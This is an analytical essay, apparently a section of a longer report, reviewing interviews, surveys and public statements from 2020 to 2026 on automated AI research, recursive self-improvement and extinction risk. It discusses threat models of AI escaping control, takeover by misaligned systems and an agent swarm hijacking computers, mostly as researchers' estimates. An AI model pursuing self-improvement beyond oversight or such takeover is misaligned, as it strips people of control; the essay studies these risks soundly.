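Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They asked directly about an intelligence explosion and had the researchers explain their answers. Because the sample is so small, these explanations are more informative than the percentages.

### Who took part and what the interviewer asked

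The team sent 182 invitations, about seven for every interview. They sought prominent researchers with differing opinions rather than a random sample, made a point of including contrarians, and ended each interview by asking who else might see things differently. Nine of the 25 interviewees were academics, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. The interviewees included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

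Severin Field conducted the interviews using 14 core questions. One was whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion, defined as AI building better AI at an increasing pace until the process no longer needs people. Field had already asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year by automating its own development, and had a summary ready for anyone who didn't know it. Participants therefore had a vivid example in mind when Field asked about risk.

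The definition has no deadline, and none of the core questions mentioned extinction or asked for the probability of an explosion by a given date. The interviews are therefore evidence of whether researchers find an explosion plausible and how they rank the danger, but not of how many expect one before 2075 or how likely they think it is to end in existential catastrophe.

### Worry about automation, doubt about an explosion

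Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If the 25 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the share of the whole profession holding this view would probably lie between 59% and 93%. But 11 of them were current or former staff of the leading companies, surely far more than their share of the profession, and people who agree to an interview on this subject may well take it more seriously than those who decline. A programme that trains AI-safety researchers funded the work, which may have put some sceptics off. The worry is evidently common among prominent researchers willing to discuss automated AI research, but nobody can infer from these interviews how common it is in the profession.

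The wording may also make the 20 researchers sound more alarmed than they were. The team's chart sorts answers into three levels, "minimal concern", "serious risk" and "primary AI risk", and the 20 are probably everyone in the top two.

A different group of experts agreed less about the ranking. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the participants thought an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. But they differed widely on how likely it was and how high it should rank among the dangers of AI.

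Researchers can worry about automation without expecting an explosion. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power, and 20 ranked automation among the worst risks, so at least 11 did both. Someone might, for example, expect AI to make research only twice as fast and still fear that people would stop understanding what the machines were building.

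*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay on the interviews, explains that the doubts were mostly about the word "recursive". Participants accepted that AI can help improve AI but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound. They also disagreed about an earlier step, whether AI would match human AI researchers if developers just kept scaling up present methods. Of the 21 who gave a clear opinion, 12 expected that it would. The most common reason for scepticism was that matching human researchers would take a breakthrough, for example in memory or creativity.

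Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. (Elsewhere in the paper the number is one.) A few more, mostly academics, accepted the possibility but were not very concerned about it. One sceptical PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, yet expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

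Field sorts the disagreements about what would happen after full automation into two kinds. Believers and sceptics disagreed about whether AI could go on improving itself far past human ability, while optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether the result would be good. The optimists thought people could still set the goals and enjoy faster science and better medicine. These two disagreements correspond closely to the explosion and outcome terms in the formula, and a person could take either side of one regardless of their view on the other. Field doesn't say how many were optimists or pessimists, which would be the most useful figure for judging how many researchers think an explosion would end badly.

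### The reasons for worry

The most common concern, in 18 transcripts, was that automated AI research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17, participants worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand, regulate or control it. Six raised the concentration of power and another six the loss of jobs or of human relevance. Three thought commercial pressure would lead companies to neglect safety.

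None of these five concerns is specifically about extinction. The two most common could include it, because faster progress would leave less time to stop an engineered pandemic or to notice that AI systems were escaping control. But they could just as well include fraud and cyberattacks, from which humanity would recover. One of the six researchers who worried about power thought that whoever automated AI research first might gain permanent control over AI development. That would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk only if it led to control over everyone else. Lost jobs and commercial pressure are not existential harms in themselves.

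The interviewer also suggested the most common answer. One core question asked whether automated AI research might be a source of risk or "significantly" amplify other risks, so some of the 18 may have agreed with an idea they would not have raised themselves. No core question prompted the 17 who worried about the pace, so that figure is a little more convincing.

Many participants thought the public might not see the acceleration happening. According to Field, 20 gave a clear opinion on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep their best models internal, six expected some mixture, such as selling a weaker version, and four expected a full public release. Secrecy would make it harder for governments to adapt in time and could widen the gap in opinion between researchers inside the companies and those outside.

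### Company researchers and academics

That gap was already large. Every participant from a leading company had thought seriously about recursive self-improvement, and they said they discussed it regularly at work, with their managers' encouragement. Academics had generally thought about it much less. Company researchers also tended to see a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Toner and colleagues likewise found the idea widespread among the leading developers but almost unheard of in many other circles.

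There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A researcher at a leading company expected change to be gradual and easy to observe, and another thought automated AI research might not matter much.

Twenty of the 25 researchers ranked automating AI research among the worst risks. Nine of the 25 were academics, so at least four academics were in that group. The divide therefore seems to be more about whether an explosion is likely than about whether automating AI research is dangerous.

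Field's analysis of the transcripts may have exaggerated the divide. Field devised the categories alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have sorted people the same way. An AI model then helped to sort the participants for the charts. The published example of its instructions, which concerns opinions on the release of models, included each person's type of employer. If the instructions for the other charts did too, the AI could have read an ambiguous answer as more confident because it came from a company researcher. With seven people in one group and nine in the other, a few such readings would change the size of the apparent divide. This problem is less likely to affect what participants said about their workplaces.

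### Explanations for the divide

Company researchers mostly attribute the difference to experience. One said that people inside the companies had watched models improve for years and remembered the objections that had turned out to be false. There is good evidence that they see something others don't. Researchers at these companies often use new models before the public can, and Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations that heavy use of AI in research is real and "not merely marketing hype". One successful machine-learning researcher at their workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since made some of this experience public by reporting internal data on how AI speeds up the company's work.

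Events since the interviews also suggest that company researchers were right to expect fast progress. But their experience is mainly relevant to arrival, the first term in the formula. Nobody has experienced an intelligence explosion, so company researchers can't know first-hand whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research, or how that would end.

At the Georgetown workshop, participants with strong opinions tended to expect either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levelled off. More evidence might not bring the two sides together, because each could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slower progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could see a software problem that would soon disappear. When AI took over more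 research tasks, those expecting slower progress could reply that these were the easy ones.

The divide could come from who chooses to join AI companies, even if working at one taught people nothing about the future. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has a strong reason to join a company trying to make that happen, while someone who thinks the idea is nonsense has less reason to leave a university. Participants at the companies mentioned this themselves. The four people who had left the companies had mixed opinions about how clear the path was, which suggests that inside experience doesn't convince everyone, though some of them may have left because they were already unconvinced.

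Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their products will soon do. This is a good reason to distrust press releases, but a weaker one to distrust anonymous interviews, where an employee gains little by impressing the interviewer. Employees whose shares depend on rapid progress may still sincerely find the case for it more persuasive. Commercial incentives less easily explain why employees would call their own work dangerous. Field notes that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading companies asked the US government to support developing tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. A cynic could reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is.

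Academic habits may push opinion the other way, toward skepticism. Universities reward criticism, and AI researchers have seen decades of bold promises fail, which is a good reason to doubt the latest one. But participants also said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion could be ridiculed or even lose funding. If so, academics may avoid the subject whatever its merits, and some may never have examined the arguments closely. However, the remark about funding seems to have come from someone at a company, who may not be a fair judge of academia.

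Experience and selection probably both matter a lot, but these interviews can't show how much each contributes, because Field spoke to each person only once. The divide also affects how to read the larger surveys. If academics seldom think about an intelligence explosion, many of the researchers who judged the argument for AI Impacts may have given a first reaction.

Academic interest seems to have grown since. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Professors also worked with company staff on Chan and colleagues' paper. This suggests that the subject has become more respectable in universities, but it doesn't suggest that most academics now expect an explosion.

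#### China and Europe

Some participants thought the difference depended as much on location as on employer. A professor in China said that when he wrote about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, readers thought it was impossible or years away. He also said that Chinese AI companies cared about useful products and making money, not about AI taking over the world. Participants familiar with Germany and the United Kingdom described similar scepticism there.

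Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons speculative. They depend on a few people's impressions of what others think, and Weibo users are not a sample of Chinese AI researchers. The claim about Europe does fit Transformer's article *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, which reports that people in Washington and Westminster are likely to laugh off recursive self-improvement, while researchers in San Francisco turn sombre. But the article is comparing politicians with AI researchers, so the contrast may not be due to location alone.

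### Two earlier sets of interviews

Field's participants were more confident about automation than the eight researchers David Owen of Epoch AI had interviewed a year earlier for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Owen asked them how AI would change their own work over the next five years. Two predicted that AI agents would carry out experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of the researchers' work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of them considered a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. The other four expected helpful assistants that could fully automate few tasks.

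All eight agreed that programming would be automated before the harder work of choosing what to study. They disagreed mainly about when. Most thought that AI able to set up a well-defined experiment or fix a difficult bug would greatly speed up their research, but six doubted that AI would be able to do this soon. Judging by OpenAI's figures for October 2026, the two optimists now look closer to the truth. Owen did not study how dangerous automation would be, so these interviews are relevant only to the arrival of an intelligence explosion.

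Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson instead took full automation for granted and asked what would follow. In March 2024 they interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They told each one to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced every employee, each as able as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power went on growing at the usual rate. The researchers then estimated how long it would take to make several years' worth of progress:

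| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | About 3 times |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years of progress in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then slower |
| 5 | 3 years of progress in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

All five expected at least a threefold speed-up over some period, but only two clearly expected a tenfold one, and they stressed how uncertain they were. Most thought the time and computing power needed for experiments would hold progress back, so they expected 900 times the labour to produce much less than 900 times the speed. The fourth researcher's figures also imply that the speed-up would shrink over time, since the first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months and the next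 seven years' worth about three years. The fifth researcher's figures imply the opposite. The scenario did not specify whether the copies would get smarter, so the estimates may leave out much of the feedback that is supposed to cause an explosion.

The interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts and warned that such people probably expect faster progress than most AI researchers do. They did not ask about extinction, but one researcher was glad to hear that others expected computing power to be a bottleneck, because "a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

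## AI-risk specialists and company insiders

AI-risk specialists give much higher probabilities of disaster than most machine-learning authors do. The best recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

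### The Summit survey

The main question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer, 5%, equaled the median among the machine-learning authors AI Impacts surveyed in 2023.

The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. AI probably accounts for most of the total, given who attended, but one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. Part of the 25% may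 therefore not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody used it to do so. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and no respondent gave a date later than 2045. The specialists therefore had little doubt that AGI would arrive, which is the first term in the formula. The organisers did not ask whether an intelligence explosion would follow. People who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

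Critics objected that the invitation list favoured people worried about AI risk. People who think AGI is far away seldom make a career of AI safety, and researchers who study AI's present harms are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential security. One critic thought the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and that the organisers had also steered attendees towards certain memos before polling them. An organiser replied that a focus on existential risk was fair for such an event, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

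The objection rules out using the 25% as an estimate of what AI researchers think. The figure may not be too high for AI-risk specialists overall, because critics said some very pessimistic groups were also under-represented, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Two older surveys of specialists

Specialists gave high estimates well before the current boom. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a shorter survey in May 2021.

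| Survey | Responses | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger | 44 of about 117 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
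| Bensinger | 44 of about 117 | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Summit | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The 50-year question, which ran to 2070, is the closest of these to a 2075 deadline. Its median was half the median for all time, perhaps because many respondents in 2020 did not expect sufficiently advanced AI until late in the century.

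The median estimate in Bensinger's survey was three times that in Clarke and colleagues', even though Bensinger asked about a narrower set of disasters that excluded deliberate misuse. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, and their mean answer was about 80%. Only one of 43 people in the other survey worked there. The format may also have mattered. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number.

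### How much of the concern depends on an explosion

Clarke and colleagues also asked *how* a catastrophe would happen. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave the probability of each of five scenarios, plus "other":

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs.
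- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans possible or worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The first scenario, "Superintelligence", is the closest to an intelligence explosion. Its median probability was about the same as those of the other four, which all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and lower than the 20% for "other". The mean for each scenario was between 15% and 25%, so respondents on average assigned at least three-quarters of the probability to something other than the sudden rise of one system. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario.

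These specialists' concern therefore did not depend entirely on an explosion. But the survey can't show how much concern would remain without one, because an explosion could also lead to any of the other scenarios. For instance, a government that automated AI research might start a war with the weapons it obtained. And people may have lowered their estimates for "Superintelligence" because they came to think another disaster would happen first, not because they doubted AI could advance so quickly. The median respondent rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

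When the organisers asked Summit attendees which dangers needed more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly against more work on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current spending, so an attendee could consider misaligned AI the greater danger but oppose more work on it because it already gets most of the attention.

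### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In 2026, worry about AI self-improvement, previously expressed in anonymous surveys, began to appear in public statements. In July, employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter specifically about automated AI research. The signatories wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating this research and warned that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300.

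According to thezvi, they included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive, and both companies endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, although ACS, an Australian technology outlet, reported that they had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". Fortune (2026) describes one of their central concerns as the combination of recursive self-improvement with misalignment. But the letter gave no probability of catastrophe, so it could have been signed by someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or at one in two. It is good evidence that more than a thousand insiders take a runaway acceleration seriously, but weak evidence of how bad they think the result would be.

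### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and other researchers' replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and gave a probability. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a similar figure seemed reasonable.

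Later in the month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former company staff. One was from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose estimate appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, also took part. He gave his own estimate in an essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

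| Person | Estimate | Time span | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all"; no number | By the end of the decade | Self-improving superintelligence |
| Hubinger | More than 10% for extinction | Within ten years | Superintelligence in general |
| Hinton | 10% for extinction is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within ten years | AI smarter than people |
| Nanda | At least 10% for extinction | None given | AI in general |
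| Irving | About 50% that everyone dies | No date, but decided by actions over the next 2–10 years | Smarter-than-human AI in general |

The people who gave probabilities were talking about very capable AI however it arises, not specifically about an intelligence explosion. They may well expect it to arise through self-improvement, but their estimates can't serve as the outcome term in the formula. Coxon, who put self-improvement at the centre of his warning, gave no probability. Neither did Anna Wang of Anthropic, who wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks from "recursively self-improving AI".

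Hubinger's estimate covers only the years to 2036, so his probability for the period to 2075 must be at least as high. Irving's "2–10 years" refers to the period in which human decisions will settle the outcome, not to when people would die. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

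Most of these people do not regard their numbers as measurements. Irving wrote that he was not claiming precision, and that 50% reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such probabilities for a similar reason, but Irving and Hinton draw the opposite conclusion, that ignorance on this scale is itself a reason for caution. The numbers reflect how seriously these people take the danger, but a difference between 10% and 20% probably means little.

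Headline figures can also include both extinction and loss of control. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction through takeover. By Bostrom's definition, though, the whole 35% could count as existential risk if people never regained control.

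### Christiano, Amodei and the Future of Life Institute

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, shared the fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement. He expected that if companies built superintelligence without better alignment, people would "permanently lose control of it", after which "most people could die". *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that by November Christiano thought AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

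In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave recursive self-improvement as his first reason for wanting to slow AI development. He wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That disaster would not be existential, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful.

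Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and he proposed legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. His 25% is hard to compare with a survey answer because it depends on what he expects companies and governments to do. Other people's estimates also depend on such expectations, though few people say so.

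On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement against Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The signatories included co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, Nobel laureates, and writers such as Steven Pinker. They urged people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". In the announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, claimed that "most experts" believe people would lose control of AI that improved itself autonomously, threatening billions of lives.

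Aguirre cited no survey for this claim, and none of the major surveys of AI researchers supports it. The nearest evidence is the Cybernews poll, which covered only how plausible a major risk from self-improving AI was. The statement is also weak evidence, because many signatories were not AI researchers, and a person could object to Anthropic's political influence without expecting a catastrophe.

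### How the dates for superintelligence moved

Specialists' forecasts moved in both directions within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, but by the start of 2026 it expected the developments in that scenario to take longer. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the group's updated model gave a representative date of July 2034 for superintelligence, partly because the model now allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the risk expert Malcolm Murray says many others also pushed their dates back over the previous year, as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

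That changed within three months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This milestone comes before superintelligence, but it matters for an intelligence explosion because much of AI research is writing software.

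The group gave METR's measurements as a main reason. METR had revised its measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the forecasters more data. A researcher at Redwood Research shortened his forecasts for similar reasons. He explains in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and that the task lengths METR measured had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. Both forecasts drew on METR's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

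By its next update, the AI Futures Project itself considered METR's measure a poor basis for predicting when an automated coder will arrive, since nobody knows what length of task such a system would need to be able to complete, or whether any length would be enough.

METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace then led many specialists to shorten their timelines again in November. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, some of the November changes were late reactions to old evidence, and the report contained less new information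 than the size of the changes suggests.

Moving a forecast by a year or two makes little difference to the chance of superintelligence before 2075. The possibility of a very long delay matters more. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, yet he gave at least a 10% chance to a wait of more than 160 years.

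### Whether the warnings are marketing

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, made this point in June, after Anthropic had suggested a temporary slowdown. He argued that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had no intention of slowing down, and he called its proposal an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has suggested that leading companies may want rules so costly that smaller competitors can't afford to follow them, TimesLIVE reports. When Hubinger posted his estimate in September, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

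The researchers insist that their warnings are sincere. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". Coxon claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect from a publicity campaign. In the Palisade videos, staff said their concern was sincere and complained that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

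Such assurances prove little alone, since a marketer would give them too, but the circumstances support them. Coxon gave up his job and attacked his employer. Irving no longer works for an AI company and accuses the companies of exaggerating how much they need one another's agreement before slowing down. In May 2021, the OpenAI employees who answered Bensinger's survey gave a mean probability of about 21% that the future would be drastically worse because AI did not do what people intended. Few employees responded, but they did so 18 months before ChatGPT's release and Bensinger published their answers without names, so they had almost no commercial reason to exaggerate.

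Researchers can sincerely believe their warnings and still be wrong, and a company can profit from those warnings. The charge of hype is more convincing against the companies, because it rests on what they do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting to investors that it was a competitive advantage. In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, and described this as a small first step. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the promise wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In his example of six model generations, the waits would total 12 weeks. However, Tegmark and Häggström both think the danger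 is real and that Anthropic is failing to act on it, not that the warnings are hype.

### Colleagues who disagree

Coxon's posts are some evidence that the worry is far from universal inside the companies. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, but also that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI shared the general alarm but said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

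Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs AMI Labs, is much less worried. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he calls any estimate a wild guess but considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He gives no figure for nuclear war, so we can't tell from this comparison how small he thinks the AI risk is.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, questions whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he notes that developers have for years used each generation of models to help build the next. He says that when researchers have had models try to train and improve new AI systems on their own, the results have been minor improvements without big creative leaps. Aguirre replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such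 leaps, and cites Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Those figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, which is compatible with Thickstun's view, but they do not measure whether the ideas are getting better. A Princeton-led study that TimesLIVE mentions found that leading AI agents could carry out engineering tasks but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas.

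## The 2025 pilot study on what follows if AI progress triples

Thickstun doubts that self-improvement would lead to an explosion, while LeCun doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Most surveys cover both questions with a single estimate of risk, but a pilot study asked about them separately. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports 18 people's estimates of the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, and of the chance of extreme events if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, helped run the study.

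Eight of the participants were experts in forecasting AI. METR invited people who had done technical research in the field or had experience predicting its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one a master's degree in a related area, and three had done research in machine learning. The remaining three presumably qualified through their forecasting, so the group only partly resembles the machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

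The other ten were superforecasters without special expertise in AI. Each had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or been highly accurate on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

### Effective compute and the threefold test

METR asked about the pace of AI progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. In its example, developers train a new model with twice as much compute as an old one, using new algorithms that need only half as much compute to reach a given performance. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken four times the old model's compute, so effective compute has grown fourfold.

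More exactly, the growth between two models is the factor by which the earlier model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the later model. This assumes they used the algorithms of their own time and had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

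Because this growth compounds, the test is harder to pass than "three times faster" may suggest. Suppose for simplicity that effective compute had grown tenfold every year, and so a millionfold over six years. To pass the test, it would then have to grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold each year rather than thirtyfold.

The pace doesn't have to be steady. Progress could be twice as fast as in 2018–2024 in the first year and four times as fast in the second. But the two-year period has to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029.

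Effective compute is also hard to measure. Researchers used to compare models by how well they predicted text, but this misses improvements made after the initial training, including those behind reasoning models. The pilot therefore relied on an imaginary panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value. Such a panel would struggle to compare models of very different ability. Some written answers suggested that participants had understood the measure in different ways.

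Growth from any source counts towards the test, so a large enough increase in spending on chips could meet it even if AI did no research. But neither group thought physical compute was likely to accelerate much, and METR noted that even the current rate of progress may require an unsustainable rate of investment. Both groups thought improvements made after initial training were the most likely to accelerate, so their forecasts seem to be mainly about better software, which is also the route to an intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues consider.

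### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Both groups thought the acceleration was possible but unlikely. They then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability. The table shows the median answers without an assumption and with the one that brought the groups' answers closest together.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
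| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI could compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The two groups' median estimates do nearly meet, but only because the superforecasters' estimate more than doubled. The experts' estimate hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level. Even with this evidence, both groups put the chance of the acceleration happening by 2029 at about one in five.

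The agreement did not hold under every assumption. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The experts evidently saw a large gap between completing a month-long project and doing a researcher's whole job.

Neither group would have learned much from seeing AI outperform people on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this by 2027. One considered superhuman coding more or less the default outcome. Another saw at least a 50% chance that AI would score 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores, but suspected that developers would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally. A third thought RE-Bench captured too little of the novelty and open-ended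 planning that research needs.

Other writers have used the headline figures to support different claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites them as evidence that experts disagree about whether automated research could greatly accelerate AI progress. It also states that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed success on month-long projects, but that figure applies only to the superforecasters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the same 8–20% among the best evidence in favour of acceleration. Both uses are defensible because a 20% probability, though low for a prediction, is high for something without precedent.

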